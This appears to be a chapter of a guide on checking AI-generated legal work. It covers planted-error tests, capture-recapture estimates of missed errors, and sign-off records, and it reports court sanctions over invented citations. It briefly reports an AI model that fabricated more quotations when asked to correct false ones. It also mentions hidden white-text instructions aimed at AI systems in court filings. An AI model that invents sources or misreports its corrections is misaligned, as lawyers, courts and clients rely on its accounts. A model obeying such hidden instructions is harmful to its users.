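When the judge demanded an explanation, Feldman wrote a response that attributed a quotation to a real case, but the words came from an article about the case. He said he had used another AI tool, NotebookLM, to review that response. While he waited for a hearing, he submitted a brief that cited another nonexistent case.

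Feldman suggested that the AI checkers had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe him and found that AI had invented the cases. She also doubted much of the rest of his account, so the case can't show how well those tools check citations. But she held that even if his whole account were true, he would have broken the rules by submitting cases without reading them.

On 5 February 2026 the judge entered default judgment against Affable Avenue, so the client lost without a ruling on its defence. She said a major reason for such a severe penalty was that Feldman had repeatedly submitted false citations after explicit warnings. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that on 9 October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 for the work of exposing the false citations and recovering the fees. She had reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because he practised alone and had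 limited means.

### Dividing the work in the deal

The buyer's lawyers can use AI to flag possible errors and leave every decision about them to people. Suppose two strong models from different developers review all 240 statements, and together they catch 60% of the errors and wrongly flag 10% of the correct statements. If 5% of the statements are wrong, the models would flag about 30, of which about 7 would be actual errors.

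| Who | Statements | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI models | All 240 | Propose possible errors, each with a document and clause | Minutes |
| The associate, the finance lawyer and the commercial contracts lawyer | 30 in the top tier | Finish the planned check, then settle about 4 flags | The planned time plus about 20 minutes |
| The junior associate | 90 in the middle tier | Finish the planned check, then settle about 11 flags | The planned time plus about 55 minutes |
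| The junior associate | 120 in the bottom tier | Settle about 15 flags | About 75 minutes |

The flags help the lawyers most in the bottom tier, where nobody would otherwise look. The junior associate would spend 75 minutes there, and the lawyers would catch three or four of the six expected errors and save about 180 minutes of later work. In the other two tiers, reviewers should see the flags only after recording their own findings. They should never see a list of statements the AI has cleared, because they might then stop early.

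The second model can also reread the 1,140 unflagged contracts, and a lawyer can then read any where it finds a change-of-control clause. This may recover some of the 11 missed contracts with little extra work for the lawyers. They would still need to do the blind re-review, drawing its 300 contracts from those neither model flagged, because any clause both models missed would be in one of those contracts.

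## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

The buyer's lawyers based their checking times on a guess about how quickly their reviewers find errors. If the associate finishes checking the 20 top-tier statements and reports no errors, there may be none, or the associate may have missed them.

As with the partner's spot-check, a clean result is more reassuring when the review was more likely to find an error. That likelihood depends on the reviewer's or team's catch rate, the share of the errors present that they find. A team with a 70% catch rate would miss all of three errors only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so a clean result rules out three or more errors at 95% confidence. With a 10% catch rate, a clean result rules out only 29 or more errors at the same confidence level.

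A team can't work out its catch rate from the errors it found, because it doesn't know how many it missed. The firm can estimate the rate by adding errors of its own and counting how many the team catches.

### Planting known errors

Suppose the firm asks two lawyers, A and B, to review the whole report separately. Before they start, a third lawyer makes a tracked copy of the report and plants 20 seeded errors in it:

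| Kind of error | Example | Planted | Caught by A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | A lease ends in 2034 instead of 2031 | 5 | 5 |
| Changed condition | A landlord's right to refuse consent becomes a right to notice | 4 | 4 |
| Outdated clause | The report describes a clause that a later amendment replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Missing finding | The report no longer mentions a contract that the AI flagged | 4 | 1 |
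| Faulty conclusion | The report calls a supplier replaceable, although its own findings show otherwise | 3 | 2 |

The planted errors should resemble the ones AI makes. Liu and colleagues took their types of citation error from real court filings, and a firm can use errors that its lawyers have confirmed in earlier AI reports. The errors should also vary in difficulty, because reviewers tested only on blatant errors will look better than they are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded planted errors in scientific papers from subtle to blatant, and the strongest AI reviewers it tested found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest ones.

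Someone other than the person who planted the errors should check that each one is really wrong and that the data room contains the evidence to show it. It is easy to make mistakes when planting errors. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted 34 wrong scores in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and then had to discard 8 of them as invalid.

For each planted error, the third lawyer records the original wording, the planted wording and the document that exposes the error. A and B know that the firm sometimes plants errors, but not whether this report contains any. To get credit for a catch, they have to identify what is wrong, so a note such as "please double-check this lease" doesn't count. The scorer also records every correct statement that A or B challenges.

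A and B missed six of the planted errors, and those could reach the buyer if the lawyers corrected the seeded copy and sent it out. The lawyers should instead transfer the confirmed real findings to the clean original and delete the copy. Someone should then compare the final report with all 20 entries on the list. The lawyers should also keep the seeded copy out of any folder their AI tools can search, or an invented lease date may turn up in a later draft.

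### Estimating the errors that remain

Reviewers A and B together caught 14 of the 20 seeded errors, or 70%. They also found 28 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the report contained about 40 real errors (28/0.70), of which about 12 remain.

That estimate is rough because 20 seeded errors is a small sample. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 88%, which implies a total of 32 to 61 real errors, so between 4 and 33 could remain. The true uncertainty is somewhat wider, since luck also affected how many real errors the reviewers found. Measuring a 70% catch rate to within ten percentage points would take about 80 seeded errors, far too many for a report with 240 statements.

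The lawyers can also estimate the remaining errors by type. A and B caught all nine wrong details and changed conditions, but only 5 of the 11 harder errors. Suppose that 18 of the 28 real errors they found were of the two easy kinds and 10 were of the three hard kinds. The estimated totals are then 18 easy errors and 22 hard ones (10 × 11/5), so all 12 remaining errors would be hard. The lawyers should therefore recheck the amendments, the missing findings and the conclusions before anyone rereads the lease dates. A few easy errors may also remain, because a team with a true catch rate as low as 72% could still catch nine out of nine.

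The lawyers should also revise their plan, which assumed that 5% of the statements were wrong. Forty errors in 240 statements is about 17%. At that rate, the earlier formula gives a best checking time of about 15 minutes for a middle-tier statement, up from 9. It also shows that bottom-tier statements, which the plan didn't check individually, are worth two or three minutes each.

These estimates depend on how closely seeded errors resemble real ones. Litvak says it is unknown how the errors planted in the psychology papers compare with those in real papers. Software engineers have argued about this since 1972, when Mills proposed planting defects in programs before testing them. Musa and colleagues objected that seeded defects are much easier to find than natural ones, as Briand, El Emam and colleagues report in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*.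 If A and B caught only half of the real errors, the report contained 56 and 28 remain. The estimate of remaining errors could also be too high, if the third lawyer plants errors subtler than any the AI would make.

### Estimating from overlap

The firm can also make an estimate without planting errors, by comparing what A and B found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many in a second catch are marked.

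A found 24 of the real errors, B found 20, and 16 were the same. A therefore found 16 of B's 20 errors, or 80%. If B's errors are a fair sample of all the errors, A also found 80% of the total, which makes the total 24/0.80, or 30. The general formula is:

total = (errors A found × errors B found) ÷ errors both found

The estimated total here is 24 × 20 / 16 = 30 errors. A and B found 28 different errors between them, so 2 would remain, compared with 12 by the seeding method.

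The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. In practice, A and B both find the easy ones, which makes their overlap large, and both miss many of the hard ones, which leave no sign in the calculation. Splitting the real errors by difficulty shows the effect:

| Real errors | A found | B found | Both found | Found in all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy kinds | 17 | 16 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
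| Hard kinds | 7 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| All kinds together | 24 | 20 | 16 | 28 | 30 |

The separate estimates add up to 46, while the combined estimate is 30. The estimate of 28 hard errors is very unreliable because it depends on a single error that both lawyers found. If they had found two errors in common, it would have been 14.

The firm can use the seeded errors to test the overlap formula on the same two lawyers. Suppose A caught 12 of them and B caught 10, with 8 caught by both. The formula estimates that there were 15 seeded errors, but the third lawyer planted 20. If it underestimates the real errors by the same proportion, there are 40 of them rather than 30. This doesn't independently confirm the first estimate of 40, since both estimates depend on the seeded errors being realistic.

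The same bias appears in software inspection. Briand and colleagues tested overlap estimates on requirements documents with known defects. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected the documents, which were somewhat like contracts in that they described in ordinary language what a system should do. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to use. With four or more, the best methods allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, and their median error was between 5% and 16%.

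Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, and proposed a correction based on experience. But Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tried using the errors in past estimates to adjust new ones and found limits to how much this helped. The correction from 30 to 40 in the deal therefore also calls for caution, especially because it is based on only 20 seeded errors.

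Few deals have the budget for four full reviews. With two reviewers, the lawyers should treat the overlap estimate as a likely minimum. The estimate is most useful when the overlap is small. If A had found 12 errors and B 10, with only 2 in common, the formula would give a total of 60 errors, including 40 that both reviewers missed, and the lawyers would know that the review had gone badly. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that a review went well. A and B also have to record their findings before they talk, because an error that one mentions to the other would count as shared and lower the estimate further.

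### How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, both miss an error 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%.

Real pairs of reviewers usually catch fewer errors than the simple calculation gives, for the same reason that overlap estimates come out low. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. Together, two reviewers catch 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, or 75% of all errors. A third similar reviewer would raise that to about 83%, roughly what the simple calculation gives for two.

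A and B also found fewer errors together than independent reviewers would have. If the report contained 40 real errors, A caught 60% of them and B caught 50%. Independent reviewers with those rates would find 32 between them on average, but A and B found 28.

A second reviewer with different strengths would help more. One who caught 60% of both the easy and the hard errors would have the same average but would bring the pair to 84%. The firm can look for such a person by recording which kinds of error each reviewer catches. A lawyer who misses some wrong dates but reliably spots superseded clauses may be the best partner for A.

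### What experts catch in published tests

It is hard to say whether 70% is a good result, because few published studies measure how many planted errors practising lawyers or auditors catch in AI work. Bedard's registered experiment used planted errors to compare labels for who wrote the work. In He and colleagues' test on financial documents, people found about 44% of the reasoning errors.

Dong and colleagues found the same percentage in a very different task. They asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Participants first gave their own scores, then saw the AI's score and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify rather than copy, but didn't mention planted errors. The analysis used 26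 planted scores, each at least two points away from the AI's real one.

If a catch means rating one's agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Distance between the planted score and the AI's real score | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

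They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

At those rates, if 12 of the 240 statements in the diligence report were wrong, a reviewer would catch about 5 of them and challenge about 23 correct ones, so more than four in five objections would be mistaken. A reviewer who objected more readily could catch more errors but would also raise more false alarms. Under the standard statistical model of such judgements, people with the same ability as these experts could catch 71% of the errors if they also objected to 29% of the correct scores. A firm therefore has to look at both rates before deciding that one reviewer is better than another.

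The experts revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases where they saw a planted error, compared with 17% where the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their rating. The low revision rate is less worrying than it sounds, because an expert who had already scored a video correctly had no reason to change that score after seeing a wrong one from the AI. But a lawyer who notices a problem in the AI's report has to act on it, or the wrong statement will stay in. The firm should therefore count only the errors that reviewers write down as findings, not those they later say they doubted.

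The study is only a rough guide to legal work, because teaching quality is partly a matter of taste and the experts' first scores agreed only moderately. Legal reviewers, by contrast, can usually settle a question such as whether a lease ends in 2031 by reading the contract.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for AI research. People who could question an AI "audit agent" about the research records reported findings that matched planted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and the code. This suggests that access to the records behind a report helps reviewers, but the ratio alone doesn't show how many errors they still missed. For example, increases from 2% to 18% and from 10% to 90% would both be ninefold.

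### Why rare errors are easier to miss

A catch rate measured on a report with many errors may not hold for a report with few. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other items about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they were much more inclined to say that no target was present. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. Dewis, Hout and colleagues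 (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, point to drifting attention as another cause.

Lawyers who check AI reports have reason to worry about this, because errors become rarer as AI systems improve. But the size of the effect is probably different in legal review, because searching an image takes seconds, while checking a clause takes minutes of reading and reasoning.

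Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which constantly reminded them how rare the targets were. Lawyers seldom get such feedback. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, they do the opposite and broaden a category as its members become rarer. A lawyer who has seen no real change-of-control clause all day might start flagging doubtful ones. A firm can find out which way its reviewers drift by tracking both missed errors and false alarms.

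Planted targets can reduce the problem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added images that always contained a target to a search task, and told people afterwards where the target had been. In one experiment, people found 75.6% of the ordinary targets with these extra images and 68.0% without them. But when people searched for two kinds of target and the researchers planted only one, people didn't get better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items that resembled the targets the researchers planted most often, and didn't inspect more of the image.

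If the same is true of contracts, a firm that always plants wrong dates will train its reviewers to look for wrong dates. The firm should keep varying the errors it plants, and include missing findings and superseded clauses.

The result also means that a seeded test may overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in ordinary work. Planting 20 errors in a good report that already has 12 would nearly triple the total, and reviewers might become more alert than usual. A firm would do better to plant four errors in each of 20 reports, which would provide the 80 it needs for a usable catch rate while changing each report very little.

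Planting errors doesn't replace a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. The evidence for pairs is mixed. According to Becker and colleagues, one study found that a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity and another found that it didn't. In the study that found no benefit, the two searchers worked together (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*), whereas A and B work separately.

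### Planted threats at airports

Airports have run a version of this programme for years. Bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that a security officer could work for a long time without seeing one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the officer reports the weapon, the system reveals that it was a test. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

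Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where officers caught 88% of the planted images. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images for realism. The researchers had chosen extra images that were missed during screening. After correcting for this, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays and 8% of the images of bags.

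Officers can catch such images because they look fake, which raises their score without making anyone safer. Catch rates for real or realistic threats may be much lower. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different test, so it can't be compared directly with the 88%. Still, a firm should not assume that reviewers who score well on planted errors will catch real ones as often.

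A planted error in a diligence report can also look out of place. The third lawyer may write more tersely than the AI, or change a date in one paragraph and forget to change it in a table. The firm can have the AI phrase the wrong statement in its usual style, then search the report for anything that contradicts it. After the review, the scorer can ask A and B which errors they thought were planted and why. If they recognised some from the wording alone, the scorer should leave those out of the catch rate.

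Airports can judge individual officers because each one sees a steady supply of planted images, but a law firm has far fewer seeded errors with which to test its reviewers. In the deal, reviewer A caught 12 of the 20 seeded errors and reviewer B caught 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. If A kept catching 60% and B 50%, the firm would need to test both on more than 100 seeded errors before it could say with much confidence that A was the better reviewer.

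## Resolving findings and signing off

People often notice an error without acting on it, so the firm needs a fixed route from each reviewer's finding to the text that the buyer receives. The junior associate's finding about the supply agreement could go through these steps:

| Step | Who does it | What they write in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Record the finding | The junior associate | The report relies on clause 14.2 of the 2019 agreement, which the 2022 amendment replaced |
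| Decide whether it is material | A senior associate on the deal | Material: the buyer may need the supplier's consent before closing |
| Settle any dispute | A commercial contracts lawyer who neither drafted nor reviewed the statement | The right to terminate on 90 days' notice no longer exists, so the statement is wrong. Whether the new clause covers this sale is an open point |
| Correct the text | The lawyer who ran the AI review | New wording in the statement, the summary and the draft sale contract |
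| Check the correction | The finance lawyer | The new wording matches the amendment. The old wording was still in one table and is now gone |
| Confirm the version | The person who sends the report | The file is the one the partner approved |
| Sign | The partner | Name, date and version |

An error is material if it could change a decision based on the work. The senior associate can ask whether the buyer would pay less, demand protection, delay or walk away if it knew the truth. A wrong expiry date is probably material for the main warehouse and immaterial for a car park. Before calling any finding immaterial, the senior associate should group the findings by customer and supplier, because five small errors about the same hospital group could be material together. The lawyers should correct immaterial errors too, but they needn't delay the conclusion to do so.

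### Settling disputes

The lawyer who ran the AI review may want to defend the report, and the reviewer may want credit for a confirmed finding. A third lawyer should therefore settle any dispute between them, reading the contracts before their arguments. In the example, the drafter might object that the buyer is acquiring the parent company, while a subsidiary signed the supply agreement. That may mean the buyer doesn't need the supplier's consent, but it doesn't restore the 90 days' notice. The third lawyer can confirm the error about notice at once and leave the question of consent open.

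Sometimes lawyers can't settle a question from the documents they have. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes AI-generated court transcripts that appeared to carry a real transcriber's signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had not certified the documents. Similarly, if it is unclear whether the parties to the supply agreement ever signed the 2022 amendment, someone should ask the seller for the signed copy.

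If a dispute affects a conclusion that the deal partner has already given the client, a partner from outside the deal should decide it. A junior associate must be able to take the dispute to that partner without the deal partner's permission. If nobody can settle it before the report is due, the report should present it as an open question and explain what the buyer risks under either answer.

### When one finding should widen the review

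A reviewer can probably infer little about the rest of the report from a mistyped date. But the supplier error may recur elsewhere, because the AI described a contract without taking its amendment into account.

Suppose 36 of the 240 statements concern contracts with amendments, and reviewers A and B have already found six errors among them. A commercial contracts lawyer rereads all 36 with the full set of amendments and finds five more, bringing the error rate to 11 in 36, or about 30%. At that rate, the earlier formula allows 18 minutes to check a middle-tier statement, up from 9. Even a bottom-tier statement now warrants five or six minutes.

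Judge Jerry Edwards widened his check in this way in a Louisiana injury case, *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* (Edwards, 2026). He noticed that two citations in the plaintiff's brief did not support the sentence they followed, and one contained a quoted phrase that was nowhere in the cited case. He then checked the brief's other citations and found six more false quotations.

Two weeks later Lowe's asked him to extend the inquiry to the plaintiff's entire law firm. Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing 'Systemic Issues'* (2026) reports that Lowe's alleged an "unchecked habit of misstating law" and that one of the plaintiff's lawyers urged the court to ignore the unsolicited input. Lowe's had an obvious interest in making the problem look large, but a firm that finds a fault in its own process should still check its other recent work before an opponent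 does.

The lawyers on the deal should look for the cause of every material error in the top tier. If they find the cause, they should recheck every statement it could affect, in all three tiers. If they can't, they should recheck the whole top tier, which takes about ten hours.

The cause may also lie in the documents. Hopkins mentions a litigant who hid instructions for AI systems in court filings, using white text on a white background. If the lawyers found such text in one of the seller's files, they would need to search all 1,200 contracts for more and run the AI review again on copies with the hidden text removed.

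### The Louisiana case and the unread correction

W. Paul Wilkins, one of the plaintiff's lawyers in the Louisiana case, used Claude to write the brief. A law clerk reviewed the draft at his request and found invented quotations. Wilkins told Claude about the errors and asked it to correct them. In his order of 18 May 2026, the judge wrote, "Instead, Claude just made up more stuff" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff*, 2026). Wilkins filed the new version without reading it.

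A second check after the correction would have stopped this. The clerk had already found false quotations by comparing the draft with the cited cases, and only had to do it again. The judge praised Wilkins for his candour but fined him $1,000 and, according to The Straits Times, ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. Wilkins promised that a person with a law degree would check every citation and quotation before future filings.

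Whoever checks the quotations will have to compare the exact words, because a check of the general meaning would have missed two errors in one filed brief. One quotation had "policy" where the court had written "purpose", and another had "tortfeasor" instead of "defendant".

The buyer's lawyers can limit the rechecking by replacing only the sentences that are wrong. They have 33 errors to correct, 28 from A and B's review and five from the wider check. If they asked the AI to write the whole report again, and it made errors at the 17% rate they estimated, the new draft would contain about 40. If it rewrote only the 33 sentences, the same rate would produce five or six errors. An AI that is told what was wrong should do better, but the Louisiana brief is a reason not to assume so.

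Someone who did not write the corrections should compare each one with its source. Software can then show every difference between the old and new versions, including any made by accident. The lawyers also have to find everything that relied on the old statement. Correcting the report won't help the buyer if the condition about the supplier's notice stays in the draft sale contract.

### The JMOR case and the wrong draft

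In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), the lawyer Barry Leff asked Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal to review a trial court's order. His petition claimed that the appeals court had "repeatedly" granted such requests, and cited a decision by that court that did not exist. The appeals court dismissed the petition and told him to explain himself.

Leff said that he normally has AI do the research and write a first draft, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so here and had removed all the false citations, but had then opened the wrong version while making his final edits and filed the AI's original draft. On 12 August 2026 the court held that this did not excuse him and referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

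If his account is true, the missing step was to check that the version he sent was the approved one. Leff has promised to do this in future. Software makes it easy by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a comma in the file. The partner records the code when approving the report, and the person who sends it calculates the code again. If the codes differ, the report doesn't go out until someone has compared the versions and the partner has approved the new one.

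Such a record would also help an honest lawyer prove what happened. The Florida court only repeated what Leff "allegedly" did, and it had reason to be careful, because other lawyers have offered similar explanations. In a defamation case involving MyPillow, a lawyer said his colleague had "mistakenly filed" a draft. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the judge found no proper explanation for the errors and fined both lawyers $3,000. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes an order about another lawyer who blamed an early draft for false quotations. The court had also caught that lawyer misrepresenting a case.

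A version check would not have saved Leff's petition, though, because the revised draft that he said he had meant to file, which he later gave the court, left out the law that defeated his argument. Florida courts had held since at least 1979 that they could not hear such a petition. Leff's citation check could not reveal these omissions, so he also needed to search separately for law against his client.

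### What a signature should cover

In a case against Walmart in Wyoming, a motion with eight invented citations carried three lawyers' signatures. According to Bloomberg Government's *Morgan & Morgan Lawyers Fined for 'Hallucinated' AI Citations* (2025), two of the three had played no part in creating the motion, but the judge sanctioned them along with the drafter. The Straits Times reports that in Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from her district's court for two years. She warned local lawyers who put their names to other people's filings about "serving as a rubberstamp".

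The partner in the deal can't reread 1,200 contracts, but before signing, they should read the log of material findings and open the contracts behind the conclusion, including those with the largest customer, the hospital group and the bank. The partner also has to be free to refuse to sign. The signature adds almost no assurance if the partner first sees the report half an hour before the client expects it.

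### What professional rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is the closest guide for the buyer's lawyers because it covers legal work outside court as well as filings. It is advice about professional duties, not law. As Williams quotes it, the right amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task". Lawyers may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis" for relying on the tool's results. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* cites the same opinion for the principle that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work, whether or not they used AI.

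The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules from 1 June 2026. Part 161 allows lawyers and parties to use AI for court papers and says they should not have to disclose it. The duty to "carefully review" a paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material is in an appendix, as a model rule that a court may adopt. Under that model rule, signing the paper certifies that the review took place. The New York Unified Court System's *New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice to lawyers, presents the review duty as part of the new rule without making clear that it applies only if a court adopts it.

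New York lawyers may not file invented cases even before a judge who has not adopted the model rule, because under older rules their signature already certifies that the paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous argument. Florida goes further. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing there certifies that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited, according to *Florida's New AI Rule* (Nicholson and Moreno, 2026). The court in Leff's case relied on that rule. Neither state's rules cover the deal report, because the lawyers won't file it in court.

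Auditors have more detailed record-keeping duties. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1215* requires the file to show that the auditors did the work, who did it, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to understand from the file what the team did and concluded. The version of *AS 1215* for 15 December 2026 keeps these requirements. The PCAOB has cut the time for assembling the final file from 45 days after the report's release to 14 (Federal Register, 2024).

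A companion standard, AS 1220, requires a second approval from an experienced auditor outside the team, who must evaluate the team's most important judgements. The client may not use the audit report until that auditor agrees to its release. The PCAOB postponed amendments to both standards along with QC 1000, its new standard on firms' quality control. It has since amended QC 1000 again, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but kept the effective date of 15 December 2026.

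None of these audit standards is specific to generative AI. Fieldguide gives the example of an inadequate AI-assisted file that names the tool at the top of the page but doesn't record which contracts it read, how the team resolved the exceptions it flagged, or who approved the conclusion. An inspector can't tell whether an unrecorded check was done. Fieldguide sells AI audit software, but the point follows from the standard's own wording.

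### How careful is careful enough?

Williams objects that rules of this kind require careful review without any evidence of how well reviewers catch errors. A signature then certifies that a review happened, but not that it caught the errors. Opinion 512's allowance for earlier testing has the same weakness, because a lawyer may have tested a tool on short documents and then used it on long ones, or the developer may have changed the model since the test. The buyer's lawyers need 352 error-free audits before they stop checking the middle tier, and they could not work out that number from the phrase "reasonable basis".

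The objection is weaker for invented citations. The standard is clear, since a filing must not contain any, and a lawyer can meet it by opening every cited case. Williams agrees that citation checking is a defined task with adequate tools. Misread clauses and omissions are harder, because no lawyer can promise to find all of them.

Defenders of the rules reply that someone has to answer for the work, and a court can't discipline software. The lawyer John Browning makes this point in the title "Robot Lawyers Don't Have Disciplinary Hearings—Real Lawyers Do", included in Browning and Brescia's *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*. Courts have also lost patience with lawyers who say they didn't know the risks. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida appeal court quotes a federal court's view that ignorance is no longer an excuse, if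 it ever was one.

Larger penalties give a lawyer more reason to check. If the penalty for missing a top-tier error were equivalent to 6,000 minutes instead of 100, the junior lawyer's best checking time would rise from zero to the 20 minutes the buyer needs. But if only one in ten missed errors were discovered, the expected penalty would be 600 minutes and the best checking time about 9 minutes. A penalty also doesn't show the lawyer which statements are likely to be wrong. And it does little for people without a lawyer, who must give the same certification under New York's model rule but often have no training in legal research.

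Both sides are therefore partly right, and a firm doesn't have to wait for them to agree. Rules can be more specific about where AI is unsuitable. New York's court system, for example, tells its judges and staff that general-purpose AI tools are not suitable for legal writing and research. A firm can also have the signing partner state what the reviewers checked and how many planted errors they caught, so that the client can judge whether the review was careful enough.

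### A one-page record for the deal

Suppose the lawyers carry out the search for missed contracts as planned. They read the 40 largest unflagged contracts and a random 300 of the others. The 300 include three scanned leases that the AI missed. The lawyers then read the remaining 110 scanned leases and find seven more that it missed. Finally, they read a new random sample of 200 from the 690 contracts that nobody has read and find no more misses. At 95% confidence, the AI missed at most eight of those 690.

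The partner could then sign this record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Report version 7, with its hash, the AI model used and the date of the run |
| Conclusion | The sale puts 14% of revenue at risk through one hospital group. The buyer may also need a supplier's consent before closing |
| Statements checked | All 240, by reviewers A and B separately, against the contracts. A commercial contracts lawyer reread the 36 that concern amended contracts |
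| Errors found | 33, of which 4 were material. The finance lawyer checked every correction |
| Catch rate | A and B together caught 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70% (95% range 46% to 88%) |
| Errors probably left | About 7 of the 240 statements (range 0 to 28) |
| Search for missed contracts | Two associates read 650 of the 1,140 unflagged contracts without seeing the AI's answers and found 10 with the clause. Up to 8 more are possible, all among the smaller contracts |
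| Disputes | 3 settled by a lawyer who had neither drafted nor reviewed the statements |
| Open points | Whether the supplier's consent right covers this sale. Whether the hospital group will object to the buyer. The joint venture agreement, which the seller has not provided |
| Not checked | 490 smaller contracts that only the AI read. The seller's revenue figures against bank records. Any agreement that neither the data room nor public records mention |
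| Approval | Partner's name, signature, date and time |

The planted errors implied a total of 40 errors, and the lawyers found 33, so an estimated seven remain. This estimate is as uncertain as the catch rate it is based on, and it doesn't show which tier the errors are in. A partner who finds it too high can pay for another reading of the 30 top-tier statements. The buyer can also ask the seller to promise in the sale contract that it has disclosed every change-of-control clause, so that the buyer has a claim if one of the eight possible misses is real.

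Some partners will hesitate to put such an estimate in writing, because a client who later loses money could use it in a negligence claim. That risk is real, and a firm should take advice on the wording. But without the record, the firm would have trouble proving that anyone had checked the report, and the buyer would go into the negotiation believing that all 240 statements were correct when about seven were probably wrong.
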